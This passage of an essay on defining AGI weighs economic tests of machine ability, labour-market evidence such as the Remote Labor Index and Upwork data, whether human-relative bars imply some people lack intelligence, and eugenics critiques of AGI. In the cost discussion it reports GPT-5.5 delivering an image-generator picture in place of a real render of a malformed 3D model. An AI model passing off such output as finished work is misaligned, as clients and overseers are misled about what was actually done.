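The model supports the economic argument, since a machine slightly below the median harms most people more than one far above it does. But this result depends on several assumptions, including that there are always more problems worth solving than people and machines can take on, so nobody is unemployed. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy in which machines outnumber those problems. There, everyone less knowledgeable than the machine loses their job, so a machine at the 42.5th percentile would put 42.5% of people out of work.

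Another assumption is that knowledge forms a single scale. Real machines perform better in some areas than others, so it is hard to assign one a percentile. Even on a single scale, the same machine might count as basic in a country with a highly educated population and as advanced in a poorer one, so a fixed global bar for AGI would not predict the machine's effect in either country.

### Helping workers and replacing them

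Companies have already replaced some ordinary workers with machines. Ide and Talamàs note that the payments company Klarna automated more than 700 customer service jobs with OpenAI's models. But the most careful studies are about machines that help people who stay in their jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In an earlier version, the researchers estimated the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. They suggest that the assistant spread the best agents'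 methods to the rest.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found shorter chats and higher customer ratings. It found no drop in the number of customers who had to try again, and some evidence that the AI tool disrupted top performers' work.

These results fit Ide and Talamàs's account of a machine that only advises. The assistant may be no better than a good agent, but it is still useful to all weaker agents. But a 34% gain in novices' productivity with an assistant doesn't show that a machine could do their job alone. The assistant may even make novices more attractive to hire, because they cost less than experts and the productivity gap between them has narrowed.

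### The Remote Labor Index

Testing whether machines that match workers could also replace them requires giving the machines whole jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it is at least as good as the professional's version.

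The share of projects the AI succeeds on has risen quickly. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model the company released in November 2026, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited are a demanding comparison group, with an average of 2,341 hours of work on the platform Upwork. If an equally skilled professional redid every project, her work would probably match or beat the original only somewhat more than half the time, so human level on this index is well below 100%. The projects cover 23 categories of work. A freelancer who specialises in one or two of them probably could not complete as many as 41% of the projects, so Fable 5.2 can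 do a larger share of this work than almost any one person, though it still fails at most of it.

Current AI models have uneven abilities, unlike a below-average worker who does everything slightly worse. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer. The models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or testing a game in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly.

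The comparison also depends on price, as it did in the worked example. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, which is more than the professionals' average fee. At a 41.3% success rate and the same price per attempt, each success would cost about $360. Many attempts will have cost less than the limit, but these figures also leave out the cost of checking the work. GPT-5.5 once delivered a convincing picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and the model was malformed. An automated judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work acceptable, nearly three times the share that human judges accepted. For now, employers therefore have to pay people to find the machine's failures.

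Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure how much AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects if clients always choose the cheapest successful option. Suppose one project costs $1,000 and another $200, and a machine can do only the cheaper one, for $20. The machine has automated half of the projects but reduced the total cost by only 15%, from $1,200 to $1,020.

The index also excludes physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. Its set of projects is fixed, whereas clients in a real market change what they ask for. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, contrasts the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of human comparative advantage, and the index measures only the growth of AI's abilities.

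### What has happened to jobs so far

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Education, experience and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

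This is roughly what the worked example predicts when output adds up, because clients who can get adequate work from a machine have less reason to pay for a slightly better person. But a 7% fall over more than three years is modest. A comparison over time can also pick up other market changes, such as the end of the pandemic boom in remote work.

AI also creates work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 summary of research with Upwork, reports that projects involving AI have larger budgets. The fuller account, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), attributes the difference much more to the number of hours clients buy than to the price per hour. It also cites recent studies in which AI affected hiring more than wages. In the worked example, workers could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, but so far employers seem to adjust mainly by hiring fewer people.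 OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products create work, and the larger budgets are little evidence of what happened to people whose projects disappeared.

Layoffs are harder to interpret, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace people with AI without saying so. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers have typically laid off or discharged more than 1.5 million people a month in recent years, so these cuts are about 1% of the six-month total.

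So far, machines that fail at most freelance projects have changed how some employers hire but have not transformed the economy. This is only weak evidence against the argument's prediction, because companies take years to reorganise their work and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between mid-2026 and November.

### Large economic effects from narrow machines

If a cheap, mediocre machine transformed the economy, that would not show it was generally intelligent, because technologies with no intelligence have had large economic effects. Power looms displaced most of Britain's handloom weavers, who numbered some 240,000 in the 1820s. Automatic exchanges took over the work of connecting telephone calls, which had employed hundreds of thousands of American women. The shipping container, a steel box, changed where the world makes its goods.

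The profit measure in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI has this defect because a company can make large profits without general intelligence. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and nobody concluded that its system for placing advertisements was an AGI. Conversely, a machine as versatile as a person would replace hardly anyone if it cost $10,000 an hour to run, but its price would be no reason to deny that it had general intelligence.

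The economic argument therefore needs another premise to reach its conclusion about AGI, perhaps that "AGI" should mean AI that transforms the economy. That definition would suit people who use the term to warn of mass unemployment, but whether a machine counts as generally intelligent would then depend on wages and electricity prices, so a rise in the minimum wage could make it an AGI.

The variety of work a machine can do is better evidence of general intelligence than its effect on the economy. An ordinary job involves more than its main task. A receptionist answers the telephone, calms an angry visitor, notices that a parcel is meant for the company upstairs, and works out what to do when the lift breaks down. A machine that did many such jobs acceptably would need a wide range of abilities and would have to deal with situations nobody had prepared it for. That is a reason to call it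 generally intelligent, even if it did each job worse than most people who do that job and never earned its owner any money.

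## Does a human-relative bar imply that some people are not intelligent?

Some people could not work as a receptionist, even badly. If a machine has to do jobs like this to count as generally intelligent, it seems to follow that these people are not generally intelligent. The objection is an argument about L, the level of ability that a definition of AGI requires:

1. Something is generally intelligent only if it reaches L.
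2. The same standard applies to people and machines.
3. Some people do not reach L.
4. Therefore, some people are not generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The third premise is true of any bar set above the least able person's ability, and lowering the bar within that range only changes how many people fall short. Suppose L is the ability of a clerk at the 30th percentile of clerks. Three in ten clerks are below it, as is everyone who could never have got the job. Requiring several abilities at once excludes even more people.

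A bar for general intelligence that every person could meet would be useless, because almost any machine could meet it too. It would have to be low enough for people in the last stage of dementia, who may be unable to speak or recognise their families.

The objection applies especially to Hendrycks and colleagues, who call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" but set the bar at a well-educated adult. A man who left school at 14 would not reach it. So either he does not have general intelligence, or it is possible to have it without reaching the bar.

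Some researchers, including Goldfeder and colleagues and Majumdar, accept the conclusion for everyone because they deny that human intelligence is general. This view singles nobody out, but it provides no term for what nearly all people have and a chess program lacks.

### Denying that the bar is a requirement

Reaching L might be enough for general intelligence without being necessary. Similarly, anyone who has swum the English Channel can swim, but many people who can swim couldn't cross it. People already treat the highest bars for intelligence this way. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires a machine to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. The smartest humans don't meet it, since they can't outperform themselves, but people still consider them intelligent.

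If a score of 100% is sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence, falling short of it doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57% and concluded that it was well short of AGI, but it might already have had general intelligence, as a person with the same score would. Someone who requires that score of machines but not of people is holding machines to a stricter standard.

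Yampolskiy imagines a company that invites the public to try its new AI. The AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and the company explains that it is human-level AI and that most people can't do these things either. Most customers would feel cheated, even though the company judged the AI by the same standard as a person.

There is good reason to test machines on more abilities than people, even if both are held to the same standard. An examiner knows that a man who fails algebra can almost certainly hold a conversation and find his way home, whereas a machine that passes algebra may be unable to do either. But failing at something most people also fail at is no reason to deny that a machine is intelligent.

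One could also reject the first premise by arguing that the bar measures market value, not intelligence. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to economically valuable work. *Unsocial Intelligence* also describes a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Most people would fail, and nobody would call them unintelligent for that. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once provided for a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. The panel would have been deciding about commercial rights, not anyone's intelligence.

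If AGI is defined by economically valuable work, the definition doesn't imply that anyone is unintelligent, but it also doesn't define general intelligence, despite its name. And it may replace the insult of being called unintelligent with that of being called economically worthless. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that such definitions assume other kinds of work are less valuable. For example, they count the work of a hired cook, but not that of a father who makes the same meals for his children without pay.

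### Judging people by their kind

The second premise is false if the standard for humans is the kind of mind they have rather than their individual scores. A dog that has lost a leg still belongs to a four-legged kind, and a woman who can no longer reason after a brain injury still belongs to a kind of being that reasons. Feser reaches a similar view by distinguishing a capacity from the damage that blocks it.

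But the dog still has three legs, and an owner who wants to know whether it can climb the stairs has to look at the dog, not its species. Similarly, the woman's family cannot tell which decisions she can make for herself just from knowing what kind of being she is.

This reply also needs a rule for sorting machines into kinds. If all language models form one kind, then a 2019 model that becomes incoherent after a paragraph is generally intelligent because its successors are. If each model is judged only by its own abilities, the standard is stricter for machines than for people. A defender could say that the injury took away something the woman would otherwise have had, whereas the old model works as its makers built it. That difference explains why she has a disability and the model doesn't, but it doesn't show that she can do more than the model.

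"Kind of mind" could instead mean the way a mind works. Maudlin's look-up table would then fail however good its replies were, and a person with low scores would pass if her mind worked in the right way. The same standard would apply to people and machines, but nobody could use it because nobody knows which mechanism general intelligence requires.

### A low minimum, a wider test or a matter of degree

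General intelligence could be a range property, which everyone above some minimum has equally. The minimum might be the ability to learn from experience, pursue several kinds of goal and cope with moderately unfamiliar situations. On this view, the first two premises are true, but the third is true of very few people. The same minimum also applies to machines and people.

However, a low minimum would also include some animals. In an experiment published in 2002, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Many of today's AI models would probably qualify too, and anyone who denies this has to name a basic ability that the models lack. Some people would still fall below the minimum, including those in a permanent coma.

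A different reply is that people who fall below L on a test have abilities that the machine lacks. *Unsocial Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who finds human flexibility in activities such as navigating a neighbourhood, dealing with market traders, raising children and managing household money, rather than in the feats of chess grandmasters or Nobel laureates. On a test that included these activities, many people with low exam scores would do far better than a machine that can only produce text.

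Widening the test doesn't help if the bar is a percentile, because a tenth of people score below the 10th percentile of any test. So the bar has to be a set of tasks rather than a rank. Whether people count as intelligent should also depend on what they can do, not on whether machines can do it too. Otherwise, if a company built a robot that could shop, cook and comfort a crying child, people who had counted as intelligent because machines couldn't do those things would no longer count, although nothing about them had changed.

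The last response is to accept a weaker conclusion, that some people have a lower level of general intelligence than others but still have some. This fits the evidence that abilities vary continuously. It also doesn't have to mean that low scorers' intelligence is less general, since someone can solve only the easier problems but do so in every kind of task.

If intelligence is only a matter of degree, there is no moment at which AGI arrives, and almost any device may have a little intelligence. Telling people that they have some intelligence is little comfort if the same is true of a calculator. When Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI in 2023, Marcus asked in *The Sparks of AGI?* whether a calculator, Siri, or Eliza (a simple chatbot from the 1960s) would count as one too.

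A low minimum works better when combined with degrees above it. Anyone who can swim a length of the pool can swim, but some swim much faster than others. High bars can mark levels of achievement above the minimum, as race times do.

### An infant, a disabled adult, an amnesiac, Stephen Hawking and a calculator

The table applies four of these standards to particular cases. The others do not settle whether a person is intelligent. If meeting a bar is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, someone who misses it may still be intelligent. A market price does not measure intelligence, and a machine's lack of one ability does not show how many other abilities a person has.

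| Case | At the adult median in every ability? | Of a kind that reasons? | Above a low minimum? | How much general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | No | Yes | Not yet | Very little so far |
| Adult with a mild intellectual disability | No | Yes | Yes | Less than most adults |
| Adult with a profound intellectual disability | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Little |
| Henry Molaison, who had severe amnesia | No, because of his memory | Yes | Yes | A lot, with one large gap |
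| Stephen Hawking | Not if the tests require speed or movement | Yes | Yes | A great deal |
| Calculator | No | No | No | Almost none |

A newborn baby can do almost nothing that an intelligence test measures, but will probably speak a language within three years. If this potential were enough for general intelligence, an untrained neural network whose developers were about to train it successfully would be generally intelligent too. It is better to say that neither is generally intelligent yet. Saying this about babies doesn't insult them, because people don't value babies for their current reasoning ability.

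Clinicians diagnose an intellectual disability when someone has had both a low IQ, usually about 70 or less, and difficulties with everyday life since childhood. Most cases are mild, and many people with a mild disability have jobs and friends and run a home with some help. They would fall short of nearly every standard researchers have proposed for AGI, but they would easily meet a low minimum. People with a profound disability may never speak and may need constant care. It can be hard to tell what they understand, since most tests depend on speech or movement. Disability advocates cited in *Unsocial Intelligence* object that the usual tests also ignore how people manage with the support around them.

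Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of facts and events in 1953, when a surgeon removed part of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Two years later he had an above-average IQ of 112. He could hold a conversation and do crosswords, and over several days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, he would have lost most or all of the 10% for storing memories. But it would be strange to say the operation removed his general intelligence. A machine that can't store memories has a serious weakness and may have others, but if Molaison was generally intelligent, storing memories can't be a strict requirement for general intelligence.

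Stephen Hawking could not have made coffee in a stranger's kitchen, as Wozniak's test requires, or cooked in one, which is among the five criteria in Marcus's 2022 bet. Motor neurone disease had paralysed him almost completely, and towards the end of his life he wrote about a word a minute by twitching a cheek muscle to control a computer. A timed test would have made one of the world's best-known physicists look incapable, and a test without the computer would have recorded nothing. A fair test therefore allows the equipment a person normally uses. The same problem arises with machines. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same games with different software around it.

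A calculator can multiply 317 by 913 faster than any of these people, but it fails the low minimum because it can't learn or do anything else. Having an ability that nearly all humans lack therefore doesn't make something generally intelligent.

### Intelligence and moral worth

The low minimum gives sensible answers in most of these cases, but it may leave out a few people. This sounds like an insult because people often treat intelligence as a measure of worth. Even Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people, wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property.

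The philosopher Peter Singer quotes Jefferson's remark in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which also contains a version of what philosophers call the argument from marginal cases. The argument challenges the common claim that humans matter more than animals because humans can reason or use language. Infants and some people with profound intellectual disabilities reason no better than some animals do, so either these humans matter no more than those animals, or reasoning is not what makes humans matter. Singer wanted to raise the status of animals, not to lower that of disabled people. He holds that equal suffering counts equally, regardless of the sufferer's intelligence.

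But Singer does not completely separate intelligence from worth. He thinks killing is usually worse if the victim can see itself as existing over time and has plans for the future, which takes some mental ability. In the 1980s he and Helga Kuhse published *Should the Baby Live?*, which defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the philosopher Émile Torres cites this book as an example of discriminatory attitudes among people whose ideas have influenced AI.

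Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that belonging to the human species does not by itself give anyone a higher moral status. In his view, similar psychological capacities give a human being and an animal a similar status. He concludes that people have to revise their beliefs about both, and in particular treat animals much better. He thinks parents have special reasons to care for a disabled child that strangers do not share in the same way.

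Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has a severe intellectual disability, rejects these comparisons. Sesha does not speak, but she loves music and responds to other people with affection. Kittay asks philosophers to get to know the people they use as examples and to admit what they don't know about them. She also argues that moral worth comes from relationships. Everyone is some mother's child, and a child's claim to care does not depend on what the child can do. Parents can meet that claim only if others support them, so strangers have duties too.

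Kittay is right that philosophers have often described disabled people carelessly, but this does not refute the argument from marginal cases, which applies to any human whose capacities really are no greater than an animal's, however few there are. Her appeal to relationships explains why her daughter Sesha matters without measuring Sesha's capacities. But animals have mothers too, so Kittay also has to explain what is special about human families.

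None of these philosophers makes moral worth depend on matching an average worker or a well-educated adult. To conclude that people below such a bar matter less, someone must also assume that moral worth requires general intelligence. That assumption would imply that a machine that passes enough tests matters more than a newborn baby, which hardly anyone believes.

### Altman's "median human"

The complaint that AI companies insult ordinary people became public in September 2023. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), a profile by Elizabeth Weil, quoted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". Weil gave this as an example of how tone-deaf Altman could be, and added that many people in the technology business used the phrase "median human". She did not report when or where he had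 said it.

Two later reports, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* and Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023), wrongly attribute the profile to the New Yorker. IBTimes UK also repeats a claim that Altman used the term on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022. That date is doubtful because the podcast appearance Weil quotes was in March 2023.

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the comparison "a bit offensive", according to IBTimes UK. The artist Jon Lam wrote on social media that the phrase had "eugenics/classist vibes" and that such language made it easier not to care about the people AI would displace.

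Altman's sentence describes a machine good enough to count as AGI. It doesn't imply that anyone lacks intelligence, since half of all people are below the median in any ability. Lam's complaint is more persuasive. Altman was describing people as units of labour that a machine could match, while his company was trying to build that machine. A person can find this degrading without taking it as a judgement of their intelligence.

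"Median human" is also a poor description of what Altman seems to have meant, which is a good professional. In the fuller version that IBTimes UK quotes, the co-worker can do anything a remote colleague could do at a computer, including "learning how to go be a doctor" or a very competent programmer. Miessler, in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, objects that someone with the median IQ of 100 would not make a solid programmer, lawyer or scientist, and suggests that the bar is more like 120. Only about one person in 11 has an IQ that high, though IQ does not decide who can do a job.

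### The charge that AGI inherits eugenic assumptions

Lam's mention of eugenics echoes a broader criticism. Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue in a 2024 paper that the wish to build AGI has roots in this movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, among them transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance humans radically, and effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

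In the Truthdig discussion, Torres distinguished two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. In the second, which began with genetic engineering in the 1970s, they looked to technologies that could directly alter individuals. Torres regards transhumanism as part of this history because eugenicists developed it in the early 20th century and wanted to go beyond humanity, not just improve it. When Gebru read Goertzel, she found the connection to AGI more direct than she had expected. By her account, he wants AGI in order to create beings that are no longer human.

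The history is partly right. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. But this history doesn't show what other people want from AGI. Gubrud, the first person known to have used the term, was warning about an arms race. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, denies that effective altruism came out of eugenics, traces it to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and adds that this way of grouping ideas could discredit anything. *Unsocial Intelligence*, which is also critical of much writing about AGI, warns that critics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is, though Globaia's summary of their paper notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in question, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of them.

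A more specific dispute concerns the definition of intelligence in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), the Microsoft paper that Marcus criticised. The definition comes from a statement that 52 academics signed in the Wall Street Journal in 1994. It describes intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly. The statement was a response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ, class and race. The signatories also asserted that average IQ differs between racial groups and that genes might be part of the reason.

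In a December 2025 episode of their podcast, Hanna and Bender recalled that the Microsoft paper had cited this statement until Bender objected in public. Bender thought the researchers had not read past the first page to the "race science". She and Hanna made a similar charge against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose ten domains come from a theory named partly after the psychologists Raymond Cattell and John Carroll. Cattell promoted eugenics, and Carroll signed the 1994 statement.

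Citing the statement as a neutral source was careless. But the definition does not mention race, heredity or who should have children, and the list of abilities would be no more or less useful if someone else had written it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination. Whether Cattell's and Carroll's categories describe human abilities well depends on the test results, not on the two men's politics.

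Hanna anticipated this answer and said that measuring and ranking intelligence is a eugenic project whoever does it. That goes too far. Alfred Binet, who developed the first practical intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, wanted to find children who needed extra help at school, and he objected to the idea that their intelligence was fixed. A ranking becomes eugenic when someone uses it to decide who should be born or have children. Bender makes the better argument that psychologists designed these tests for people, so researchers still have to show that the tests measure the same thing in machines.

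A cut-off for intelligence can be dangerous when officials apply it to people. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labelled "feeble-minded". Her daughter, whom the state's witnesses had also judged below normal, later made the honour roll at her school. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this kind.

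A machine's score implies that some people are not intelligent only if we accept the objection's first premise, that nothing below the bar is generally intelligent. Researchers don't need that premise to find out whether a machine can do what a well-educated adult can do. They can report that it matches such an adult in reading and mathematics but not in memory, without setting a cut-off that could also be applied to people.
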